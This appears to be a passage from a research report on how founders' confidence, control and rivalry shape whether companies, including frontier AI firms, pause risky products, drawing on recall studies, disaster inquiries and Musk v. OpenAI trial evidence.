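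This is the best evidence from company data that a leader's personality can make products more dangerous by making the company compete harder. It is only indirect evidence about competitive identity, because aggressiveness here meant the company's behaviour towards competitors in general, not the leader's feelings about a particular one, and because a company that launches more products has more chances to launch a bad one. The main sample also included only leaders who stayed in the job until 2010, so it missed any forced out earlier by a crisis, though the conclusions held when the researchers dropped the longest-serving leaders.

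Wowak and colleagues treat a recall as evidence of a safety failure, while Mayo and colleagues treat it as a decision to admit one. Wowak and colleagues found that the link between stock options and recalls was strongest among new chief executives, and Mayo and colleagues found that new chief executives recall more products overall. Some recalls that look like carelessness may therefore reflect a willingness to admit defects. The time between discovering a defect and announcing it is easier to interpret than the recall itself, because the defect exists whatever the leader decides.

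### Settled standards and legal duties

In these studies, as at an AI company, specialists tell an executive that something may be wrong, outsiders know less than the company does, and waiting protects this quarter's results. The two settings differ in the rules that govern the decision.

A listed company cannot refuse a financial audit. It can choose the auditor and argue about the fee, but accounting standards define what the auditor checks. *Managerial ability and the going concern opinion* cites the American standard that requires auditors to modify their opinion when they seriously doubt a company's survival. Listed companies must also tell the securities regulator when they change auditors. An auditor who overlooks a serious error can be sued, so auditors have a reason to resist clients who want quick approval.

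AI safety evaluation mostly lacks these supports. Experts have not agreed on which tests a model must pass or when a company must publish a worrying result. Because an AI company can usually refuse an outside evaluation, researchers could learn more about a leader from a refusal than from a low audit fee. But late admissions would be harder to measure, because there is no common standard for when they were due.

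Rules can also limit how much a leader's attitude matters. The FDA requires companies to report the date they became aware of a defect, so researchers can measure delays in device recalls. The regulator of ordinary consumer products doesn't collect that date. George Ball, who worked on both the device and the consumer-product studies, said that looser regulation lets companies and their chief executives manipulate the timing of recalls to avoid blame. Few of the consumer-product companies had a permanent board committee for product quality, which is common among makers of cars, drugs and medical devices. But even medical-device companies, which have an attentive regulator and must report when they learned of a defect, sometimes waited months or years. Leaders of AI companies face fewer such rules and probably have at least as much freedom to delay.

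To fix a fault, a maker of heart implants may have to arrange surgery for thousands of patients, whereas an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it within hours. That should make it easier to admit a fault early. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it cannot recall downloaded copies, so admitting a fault after release warns users but does not remove the danger.

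## Founder-led and founder-controlled companies

Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, and two founders together hold most of the votes at Google's parent company. People who think founders judge risk differently from hired executives may mean that founders are more confident, are harder to remove, or care about more than money. Any of these can be true without the others. A confident founder whom directors can dismiss is less dangerous than one who elects the directors. A founder who values something above profit might turn down a profitable release.

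### Are founders more confident?

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies, from 2008 to 2012. Founders used substantially fewer negative words in their personal tweets and on earnings calls, and differences in company performance did not appear to explain this. Founders were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high, and the way they used their stock options suggested they thought the market undervalued their companies.

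The forecasts are the best of these measures, because researchers can compare them with results. Cheerful language is weaker evidence, since a founder is often the company's chief salesperson. The option measure may understate the difference between founders and hired executives. Founders who run large companies tend to own far more of the shares, so a cautious founder has more reason to cash in options early. But a very rich founder may hardly notice what the options are worth.

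Lee and colleagues built on two surveys in which the founder-led companies were much younger, about two years old on average. In 1997, Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney surveyed 219 entrepreneurs and managers of large organisations and found that the entrepreneurs were significantly more confident. Daniel Forbes found a similar difference in 2005 among 108 founders and hired managers of new ventures.

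A larger and more recent study found a different result. *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers* (Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof, 2025) surveyed 2,404 entrepreneurs, managers and employees, using two financially incentivized measures of overconfidence. It found no difference between entrepreneurs and managers, and both groups were more likely than employees to overestimate their own abilities. This can be reconciled with the S&P 1500 results because very few entrepreneurs ever run a listed company. It also means a board that replaces a founder with a professional manager should not expect someone with an ordinary person's level of confidence.

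*Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) reports that entrepreneurs considered themselves less averse to risk than managers did. In the published version, the most important difference between the two groups was that entrepreneurs had less loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. That might make the losses from a pause easier for a founder to bear, but the experiment involved losing money, not losing to a rival.

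Founders' confidence may also affect what their companies do. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* used a large survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risk, and attributed this to overconfidence. The link was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board. This is surprising because chairing the board gives a leader more power, and Kowalzick and colleagues linked holding both roles to worse recoveries under overconfident leaders.

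### Are founders harder to remove?

Many founders lose control early. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) surveyed 6,130 American startups with a median age of just under six years. A founder was still chief executive at 49% of them, and insiders held most of the board seats at only 21%. Founders need investors and experienced colleagues, who ask for shares and a say in decisions in return.

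Startups seem to be worth less when their founders keep control. Wasserman counted one level of control for holding the chief executive's post and another for holding a majority of the board, and reports that each level lowered a startup's valuation by 17.1 to 22.0%. The coefficients imply a fall of about 15 to 18%, because the published figures are how much more a startup is worth with one level less. The drop was largest at companies at least three years old. The lower of the two estimates comes from comparing the same company at different times, so permanent differences between companies cannot explain it. But the direction of causation remains uncertain, because a startup that begins to do well attracts investors who then demand board seats.

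Startups that replace a founder do worse on average, but they may have replaced the founder because they were already in trouble. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) addresses this problem by using changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, regardless of how a particular startup was doing. The paper found that replacing founders improved performance. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found more mixed results among 4,172 Danish startups. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster.

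When a company lists its shares, a founder with enough bargaining power can protect their position with dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others. If a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and those ten carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that companies with unequal votes rose from about 10% of American listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and that the recent ones are mostly founder-led technology companies. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2022), in *The rise of dual-class stock IPOs*, attribute the growth in founders' control to more plentiful private capital and to new technology that reduced companies' need for outside money. Frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of outside money, so their founders' control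 must rest more on how eager investors are to fund them.

Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that dual-class shares keep chief executives in office longer, although dual-class companies are more often run by founders. One possible reason comes from economic theory. A founder who knows more than a buyer about the company's value may hold out for a high price, and the sale may fail even when both would gain from it. The buyer needs 51 of the 100 shares to control a company with one vote per share, but only the founder's ten in the dual-class example, so they have less to bargain over. Consistent with this, a 2012 study cited by Adams and Ferreira found that control was more likely to change hands after insiders reduced their economic stake but kept their votes.

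The theory works best when a founder wants to maximize the company's value. It fits poorly when a founder has a strong competitive identity, because such a founder might refuse to sell to a rival at any reasonable price. Average tenure is also weak evidence about confrontations, since extra votes may make no difference when a founder retires willingly but decide the outcome when the directors want to remove a founder who refuses to leave.

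### Do founders care about more than money?

Some founders give up money to stay in charge. Wasserman cites research showing that self-employed people earn less on average than they would as employees, perhaps because they like being their own boss. The founder of Steria, an information-technology company, wanted to remain "master of his own destiny". He resisted taking on co-founders, offered potential employees no shares and refused outside capital. He stayed chief executive, but the company grew much more slowly. Lew Cirne accepted outside investors at his software company, Wily Technology, and the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne admitted he could not have achieved that himself, but he made sure to keep control of the board at his next company.

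*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) provides evidence on long horizons from 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002. A founder ran 361 of them at some point. These companies spent up to 22% more than the others on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. An investor who bought equal amounts of every founder-led company each July would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark, or 4.4% after further adjustments. The calculation used only information available at the time and included losses on companies that left the stock market, so it did not pick winners in hindsight.

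Fahlenbrach suggests that founders plan further ahead because they see the company as their life's achievement. But a founder who overestimates the returns on new projects would also spend more, and Lee and colleagues offer overconfidence as an explanation for the same pattern. The high share returns are evidence against overconfidence as the only explanation, as is the fact that the market did not react negatively to founders' acquisitions. The result is better evidence that founders are patient than that they are indifferent to money. They owned 11.1% of their companies' shares on average, against 2.1% for other chief executives, so long-term investment that raised the share price also made them richer.

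Fahlenbrach's results seem to contradict Wasserman's. Fahlenbrach found that companies had a 12.7% higher market value relative to their assets while a founder was in charge than under a successor, whereas Wasserman found that founders' control lowered a startup's value. But they studied very different companies. Wasserman's typical startup had 26 employees, and many of the founders he studied would never run a large company. Fahlenbrach's founders had already led a company to great size without the board or investors replacing them.

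### What success teaches a founder

Founders whose companies survived were right at least once when other people doubted them, which could teach them to discount later warnings. Ewens and Marx report that, of more than 22,000 venture-backed startups, 75% ended up worth nothing and 0.39% sold or listed for $500 million or more. Doubters were therefore right about roughly 190 startups for each one that reached $500 million.

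Suppose advisers warn 1,000 founders that their companies will fail, and 900 do. Each of the 100 surviving founders has heard one warning, which was wrong. A survivor would have had the same experience if 500 or 990 of the companies had failed, so survivors can learn almost nothing from their own history about how reliable warnings are.

Success is still some evidence of good judgment, so a founder who has survived a warning has reason to discount later ones a little. Suppose half of all founders are talented, and warnings prove right for 80% of the talented ones and 98% of the others. Warnings are then right 89% of the time overall. Among founders whose first warning proves wrong, about 91% are talented, and a second warning of the same kind will be right about 82% of the time. A sensible survivor would lower their trust in warnings from 89% to 82%, while one who relied only on personal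 experience might lower it to nearly zero. If the second warning concerns the safety of an AI model rather than the company's commercial prospects, business talent justifies an even smaller discount.

The data support only part of this argument. If success makes founders overconfident, the gap between founders and managers should be wider at large companies than at small ones. Comparing Lee and colleagues' results with those of Chochoiek and colleagues suggests that it is. But Busenitz and Barney found a gap at companies less than two years old on average, whose founders had had little time to become overconfident through success. Founders also seem to be confident before they start their companies. *I think I can, I think I can*, based on population surveys in 18 countries, found that the belief that one has the skills to start a business was the strongest predictor of starting one. Countries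 where people were more confident in these skills also had lower estimated survival rates for new entrepreneurs.

*Disposable confidence*, Outlook Business' summary of work by Lee and colleagues, attributes founders' overconfidence to disposition and hired chief executives' overconfidence to their organisations and past experience. If so, learning from success explains overconfidence better in hired executives than in founders. The kind of selection in Goel and Thakor's model could produce the same pattern without learning. Researchers would have to measure the same founders' confidence before and after they succeeded to distinguish learning from selection.

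If a founder's confidence comes from learning the wrong lesson from success, a board might be able to reduce it by presenting a list of similar companies whose critics were right. If the confidence is a lasting trait, the board would do better to form its own estimate of the risk.

### Founders at the AI companies

The research on confidence measures average differences across hundreds of companies, so it cannot show whether Altman, Amodei, Musk or Zuckerberg is overconfident. It also does not show that Pichai is more cautious because he is a hired manager rather than a founder, since managers in Chochoiek and colleagues' survey were as likely as entrepreneurs to overestimate themselves.

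How easily others can remove the leader varies much more. At SpaceX, Musk owns about 42% of the rights to the company's profits but controls more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. Neither he nor Zuckerberg can lose a shareholder vote on who sits on the board. Amodei's position depends on the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors, who could normally outvote the rest of the board to replace him, and on his six co-founders, who could side against him when they vote their special share. Altman has the weakest formal protection, since the OpenAI Foundation controls the board, yet his return in 2023 shows that a founder can be hard to remove even if he controls no votes. At Google, Page and Brin could together replace the directors who employ Pichai, so a pause there may depend on two founders who do not run the company.

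Motives are harder to establish. Anthropic's founders evidently value their special share for something other than income, since it pays none, but control could also protect the value of their other shares. Musk has linked his wish for more control at Tesla, where every share has one vote, to his discomfort at "building a robot army here and then being ousted". His discomfort could come from a sense of responsibility for dangerous machines or from a dislike of giving up power.

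Money also gives some founders an unusually strong reason to refuse a pause. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, the market valued it at $1.77 trillion. If a delay lowered that value by 1%, Musk's share of the loss would be about $7.4 billion. A founder with such a large stake might resist a pause even without any personal rivalry. Altman's decisions would be better evidence of competitive identity if he had little money at stake in them, but his influence over OpenAI does not come from owning most of it.

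### When a refusal to concede protects safety

A founder's refusal to back down can help a company keep a promise as well as meet a launch date. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that fails a certain test. A new model fails, and investors demand its release because a competitor's product is selling well. If the investors elect the board, they can replace a hired chief executive who refuses, but a founder with most of the votes can refuse and stay in office.

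Defenders of dual-class shares similarly argue that a founder with an unusual vision needs protection from impatient shareholders. Adams and Ferreira point out that the same arrangement also protects founders who are mistaken. It lets a founder ignore not only investors who demand a release but also an auditor who advises against one.

Steria's history suggests that attachment to control can slow a company down even without a safety promise. An AI founder who refused outside capital as firmly would have less money for computing power and would probably fall behind competitors. Public promises may also slow a company down. In Ronay and colleagues' experiments, overconfident people stood by their public decisions, so a founder who had announced the conditions for a pause might defend them as stubbornly as others defend a release date.

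Whether a controlling founder keeps a promise depends on whom they would feel they were conceding to. A founder who hates giving in to investors may keep a promise that costs the company money. But keeping a promise to pause can also let a rival release first, so a founder with a strong competitive identity would feel they were losing to either the investors or the rival. If losing to the rival feels worse, the founder can use the same voting control that protected the promise from investors to break it without anyone's approval.

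## Official and commissioned inquiries into failures at other companies

Investigators with access to a company's documents and witnesses can often establish who told the leader to stop, how the leader replied and what the company did next. Statistics on founders and chief executives cannot show this. But investigators study one company at a time, usually after a disaster, so they learn more about how leaders come to ignore warnings than about how often it happens.

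### OceanGate

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023, the Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable.

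Classification societies are independent organisations that check vessels against engineering standards. One had approved OceanGate's first submersible, a steel vessel called Antipodes, but none approved the Titan, and no country registered it. In a blog post, OceanGate (2019) argued that bringing an outside body up to speed on every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". In the same post, the company said it was on a path to classification.

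Rush had also come to see some safety advice as obstruction. When the expedition organiser Rob McCallum urged him to have the Titan certified, Rush complained that others in the industry were using safety as an argument "to stop innovation", according to Fortune (2023). A leader with that view can treat a warning as an attack by competitors. But commercial obstacles seem to have shaped his attitude too. OceanGate dealt with regulators in its early years but moved away from them after several Coast Guard offices questioned or restricted its plans to carry paying passengers.

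OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the first Titan hull and in January 2018 listed 26 components that needed attention. Rush met him the next day, recorded the two-hour conversation and told him their approaches were fundamentally opposed. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The agency, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December. More than 20 people in the submersible industry also signed a letter of concern that year. The Marine Technology Society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023) reports that Rush and the chair of its submarine committee "agreed to disagree" on the technical points.

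In spring 2019, OceanGate's engineering director refused to approve that summer's Titanic dives because the hull was flexing too much and its sensors gave worrying readings. Rush scheduled more test dives, and in May a pilot found a crack more than a metre long. OceanGate told its customers that the support ship had withdrawn and did not mention the crack. It fired the engineering director in July. According to the director, Rush told him that two board members blamed him for not knowing the hull would fail, so the company may have fired him over the hull's failure as well as his refusal.

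The engineering director's refusal had stopped the dives because they needed his approval. He had met many of Lochridge's concerns with hostility a year earlier, so he was hardly inclined to dissent. OceanGate had no engineering director for the 2023 season. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Rush left the post vacant to keep the expedition from being blocked. That is an inference about his motive, but whatever his reason, the vacancy meant that no engineering director could block the dives.

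The Titan's second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried people to the Titanic at 3,840 metres. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible neared the surface. Sensors recorded a lasting change in how the hull responded to pressure, but staff plotted the strain against time instead of depth and missed the change. Rush had told people these sensors would warn of danger. OceanGate then left the Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter and did not accept an offer of a protective cover for $1,750, less than 1% of one passenger's $250,000 fee.

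Rush probably believed the Titan was safe, since he piloted it himself. The Coast Guard says he kept diving because of overconfidence, financial pressure and operational demands. OceanGate spent passengers' fees as they came in and could not afford refunds, and Rush lent it $1.85 million in the year before the disaster. These debts gave him a strong reason to continue, but they hardly explain the missing cover or the failure to study data the company already had. None of these decisions involved a particular rival, so the case is better evidence about overconfidence than about competitive identity.

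Other investigators put less weight on Rush. In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticises the company's engineering and analysis, along with weak regulation. Fatimah (2025) reports in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* that the board found OceanGate did not know the Titan was damaged. The Coast Guard left open whether staff had overlooked, misunderstood or deliberately ignored the readings. The NTSB also concluded that existing rules had "enabled" unsafe operation, according to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage*.

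OceanGate's directors had the formal power to intervene, but Rush controlled most of the information they received. One director, a retired admiral, could not recall any board member opposing a plan at a meeting, and he still called Rush a hero after the disaster. Directors who admire a chief executive and depend on him for information are unlikely to judge the danger independently.

### Cruise

Kyle Vogt co-founded and ran the robotaxi company Cruise, but he did not control it, because General Motors owned about 79% of its parent company.

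On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what regulators were told, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with California's utilities regulator.

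Early news stories wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. Senior staff described themselves as "under siege" and focused on proving that the other driver had caused the accident. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer reported in a company channel that the car had dragged the woman. Senior leaders discussed this three hours later and decided to leave their public statement unchanged. Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

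Cruise staff met that day with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety regulator and California's motor-vehicle department. In each meeting they played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging themselves. They expected officials to see it in the video and ask questions, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in all three meetings. Before the federal meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and staff had prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Cruise sent the regulator the full video that afternoon, but its first two written reports left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash.

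Cruise's leaders also decided against grounding the fleet. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground it until the cars could better detect people underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the evidence did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning a very rare event. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

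Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise accepted the conclusions and disclosed that the Justice Department and the securities regulator were investigating, according to Fortune (2024). The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators and could not be certain which video the motor-vehicle department saw. Its criticism of the leaders is more persuasive than its finding on intent, because a firm working for Cruise had less reason to volunteer the criticism. Still, staff discussed the dragging openly with the police, the fire department and the city's transport agency on the same day, which suggests they were not trying to hide it.

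The leaders were focused on reporters and regulators rather than on another robotaxi company. They also had a real grievance, since the first news stories were wrong. Leaders of an AI company may similarly be so intent on rebutting a false accusation that they leave out a true and more damaging fact.

### Boeing under professional managers

Boeing's 737 MAX helps test whether professional managers handle such decisions better than founders, because Boeing's founder had left decades before the company developed the plane. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published a final report on the plane's design and certification.

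The staff traced much of the pressure to Airbus, which had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing plane. In 2011, American Airlines, long loyal to Boeing, prepared to order many of them. Boeing put aside the idea of a new plane and took the quicker option of fitting larger engines to the existing 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes it acted on false readings.

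Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new plane without training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training, which gave managers a reason to play down MCAS. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee's staff found that Boeing did not share this with the aviation regulator.

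Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production. Boeing kept the line running. Investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes mainly to the design of MCAS rather than to factory errors, so Pierson's warning is better evidence of how managers responded to a request to pause than of what caused the crashes.

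The Boeing case shows that a company can put schedule ahead of safety without a founder in charge. Boeing's conduct fits the structural explanation well, because if a large airline had switched to Airbus, Boeing would have lost orders for years. The committee's evidence cannot show whether any executive also felt such a loss personally. Competition did not make the outcome inevitable. Airbus was competing for the same customers and had no comparable failure with the A320neo, although it had moved first and so had less need to hurry.

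The regulator also failed. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. An executive who wanted to keep the planes flying could therefore point to official permission.

### Tylenol and an expensive stop

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, Tylenol's owner, recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States at a cost of more than $100 million. Its chief executive, James Burke, was a professional manager who had spent most of his career there. Tylenol had held more than a third of its market, and competitors took most of that share within weeks.

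Burke was thus willing to lose ground to rivals, but his choice was easier than the ones facing Rush, Vogt or Boeing's managers. The poisoner appeared to have tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so a recall did not mean admitting that the company had made a bad product. The deaths were already national news, and customers had stopped buying Tylenol, so continuing to sell it would have earned little. The company also had a remedy in tamper-resistant packaging. It brought Tylenol back in the new packaging before the end of the year and recovered most of its market share.

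An AI company that pauses over a worrying test result may have none of these advantages. The company is at fault, the public has seen no harm, customers still want the model, and perhaps nobody knows how long a fix will take. A leader who would have acted as Burke did in 1982 might still refuse to pause under these conditions.

Johnson & Johnson behaved very differently in 2009, when contractors for one of its divisions quietly bought defective packets of the painkiller Motrin from shops instead of the company announcing a recall. Unlike in 1982, nobody had died and the company was at fault. The contrast could reflect these different circumstances or the change of leader, since Burke had retired long before. The popular account of 1982 also relies largely on journalists, business schools and the company itself, and it has not faced as much hostile scrutiny as OceanGate's or Boeing's records.

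### Hindsight and the missing cases

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Investigators reading a dead executive's emails face the same difficulty, and witnesses have reasons to remember their own doubts as clearer than they were.

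Lochridge's inspection list, the recording of his meeting with Rush and the Cruise engineer's message were all made before anyone knew an accident would follow. That makes them stronger evidence than a former employee's later statement that disaster was bound to happen. But even records like these show only that somebody gave a warning, not how many other warnings the same leader received or how many of those were wrong.

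A larger problem is that these inquiries examine only failures. Suppose 1,000 leaders override a serious internal warning and ten of them have a disaster. Investigators study those ten and find an ignored warning every time. Nobody investigates the other 990, some of whom were right. If 1,000 similar leaders heed their warnings and only one has a disaster, overriding a warning makes disaster ten times as likely. If ten of them do, overriding makes no difference. The ten inquiries would have the same findings in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

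Leaders who cancel a launch leave even less evidence, because outsiders seldom learn whether it would have caused a disaster. Cases where a leader was too cautious are therefore as hard to find as cases where a leader refused to stop and was right.

Researchers could reduce this bias by studying near misses and comparing companies that received similar warnings, whatever happened afterwards. Companies rarely publish the records needed for such studies. OceanGate's first hull cracked in 2019 without killing anyone, and the company kept that from its customers. The public might never have learned about the crack if the replacement hull had not failed.

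## What testimony, messages and interviews show about rivalry among AI leaders

Much of what outsiders know about how AI leaders regard each other comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in which he accused them of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to found. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, OpenAI's founders testified and jurors saw years of private messages.

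Sworn testimony and messages from 2017 deserve the most weight, because lying under oath is a crime and the people writing those messages could not have tailored them to a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. Interviews deserve less weight because the speaker chooses what to tell the public, and remarks from unnamed people deserve the least because readers cannot judge the speaker's motives.

A hostile remark about a rival can express a wish to win, distrust of what the rival would do with powerful AI, or a judgment that the rival's precautions are poor. The difference matters when a leader is deciding whether to pause, because proof that a rival is careful should mainly sway a leader who worries about the rival's precautions, as in the formal model of that decision.

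### Google as the reason for OpenAI

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. The message contains an early version of the structural explanation, since Altman treats the technology as inevitable and asks only who should build it.

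The email gives no reason for objecting to Google. At trial, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, according to Fortune (2026). By that account, OpenAI was founded out of distrust of a rival's values. The account helped Musk's case, which depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity with a safety mission, but he had expressed a similar distrust at the time. In November 2015 he proposed the name "Freemind" as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Altman was seeking a $100 million commitment from Musk that autumn, so he had a reason to stress the danger that Musk feared.

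Altman also suggested a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He later proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity.

In later messages, fear of Google is hard to separate from a wish to keep up with it. These examples come from the exhibits and from emails that OpenAI (2024) published to answer Musk's claims.

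| Date | Writer | Message | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Musk | DeepMind is moving fast, and making OpenAI a nonprofit may have been a mistake | Keeping up |
| January 2018 | Musk | Without drastic action, everyone but Google will be "consigned to irrelevance" | Wish to win, or fear of Google's power |
| January 2018 | Brockman | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | Judgment about safety |
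| December 2018 | Altman | "None of us want to be Bezos here!" | Wish to win |
| October 2020 | Altman | OpenAI cannot match DeepMind without many billions of dollars | Keeping up |

Altman wrote his line about Bezos in reply to an email in which Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. Musk wrote that Blue Origin was hopelessly behind SpaceX and that Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. Altman's reply shows some concern about rank, but he was also trying to keep the goodwill of Musk, a donor.

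Musk called OpenAI a possible "counterweight" to Google. To be one, OpenAI had to be about as strong as Google, so founders who feared Google had the same reason to hurry as founders who wanted to beat it. Musk and Altman also cited the need to keep up as a reason to give up OpenAI's original structure, Musk when he questioned the nonprofit and Altman when he defended taking Microsoft's money.

None of the exhibits that Field summarises proposes a safety agreement with DeepMind. In February 2018, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow down DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, but Musk doubted that he could. The lack of such a proposal is weak evidence, though, because the two sides chose the exhibits for a dispute about a charity's structure.

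Musk twice advised his co-founders to overestimate their competitors. This guards against overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a front-runner that underestimates its lead can cut precautions more than necessary.

The emails also contain forecasts that can now be checked. In July 2017, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He also predicted that the team would solve adversarial examples, altered inputs that fool an AI system, by the end of August. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. None of these forecasts came true. Brockman both overestimated OpenAI's own work and rated the company above its rivals. However, both men were writing to their main funder and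 may have promised more than they privately expected.

### The struggle for control

In 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but not on who should control it. A draft share split gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and have the others appoint three. He wrote that this would "unequivocally" give him control at first, but that the board would probably grow to 16, leaving him with a quarter of the seats. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

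On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his plan could leave him with absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. They pointed out that he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a company that let Musk create one. They added that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They also asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him, because his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

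Brockman and Sutskever are fairly credible here because they also criticised themselves, admitting that hopes of making money within a few years had influenced them. Of the exhibits, their account of the title comes closest to showing that a leader cared about personal standing. But the contest was between partners, and there is no claim in the email that either man feared losing to a particular rival. Someone who trusted only his own judgment about safety might also have insisted on control. Altman described Musk in roughly those terms at trial, though as a defendant he gained from portraying Musk as wanting power.

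Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and told Zilis that he would try to move three or four of its staff to Tesla, his car company. If his only aim was to counter Google, taking staff from OpenAI, which was also meant to do that, made sense only if Tesla had a better chance. Weeks earlier, he had written that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google. His message to Zilis fits both a strategic judgment and a preference for a company he controlled.

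The quarrel later became more personal. In February 2023, Altman texted Musk "You're my hero" and said that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for any hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI the next month. He may have sincerely feared what OpenAI would do, but from then on he was also warning about a competitor.

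### Murati's account of a safety review

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the testimony that bears most directly on a safety decision. In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

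Murati said she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

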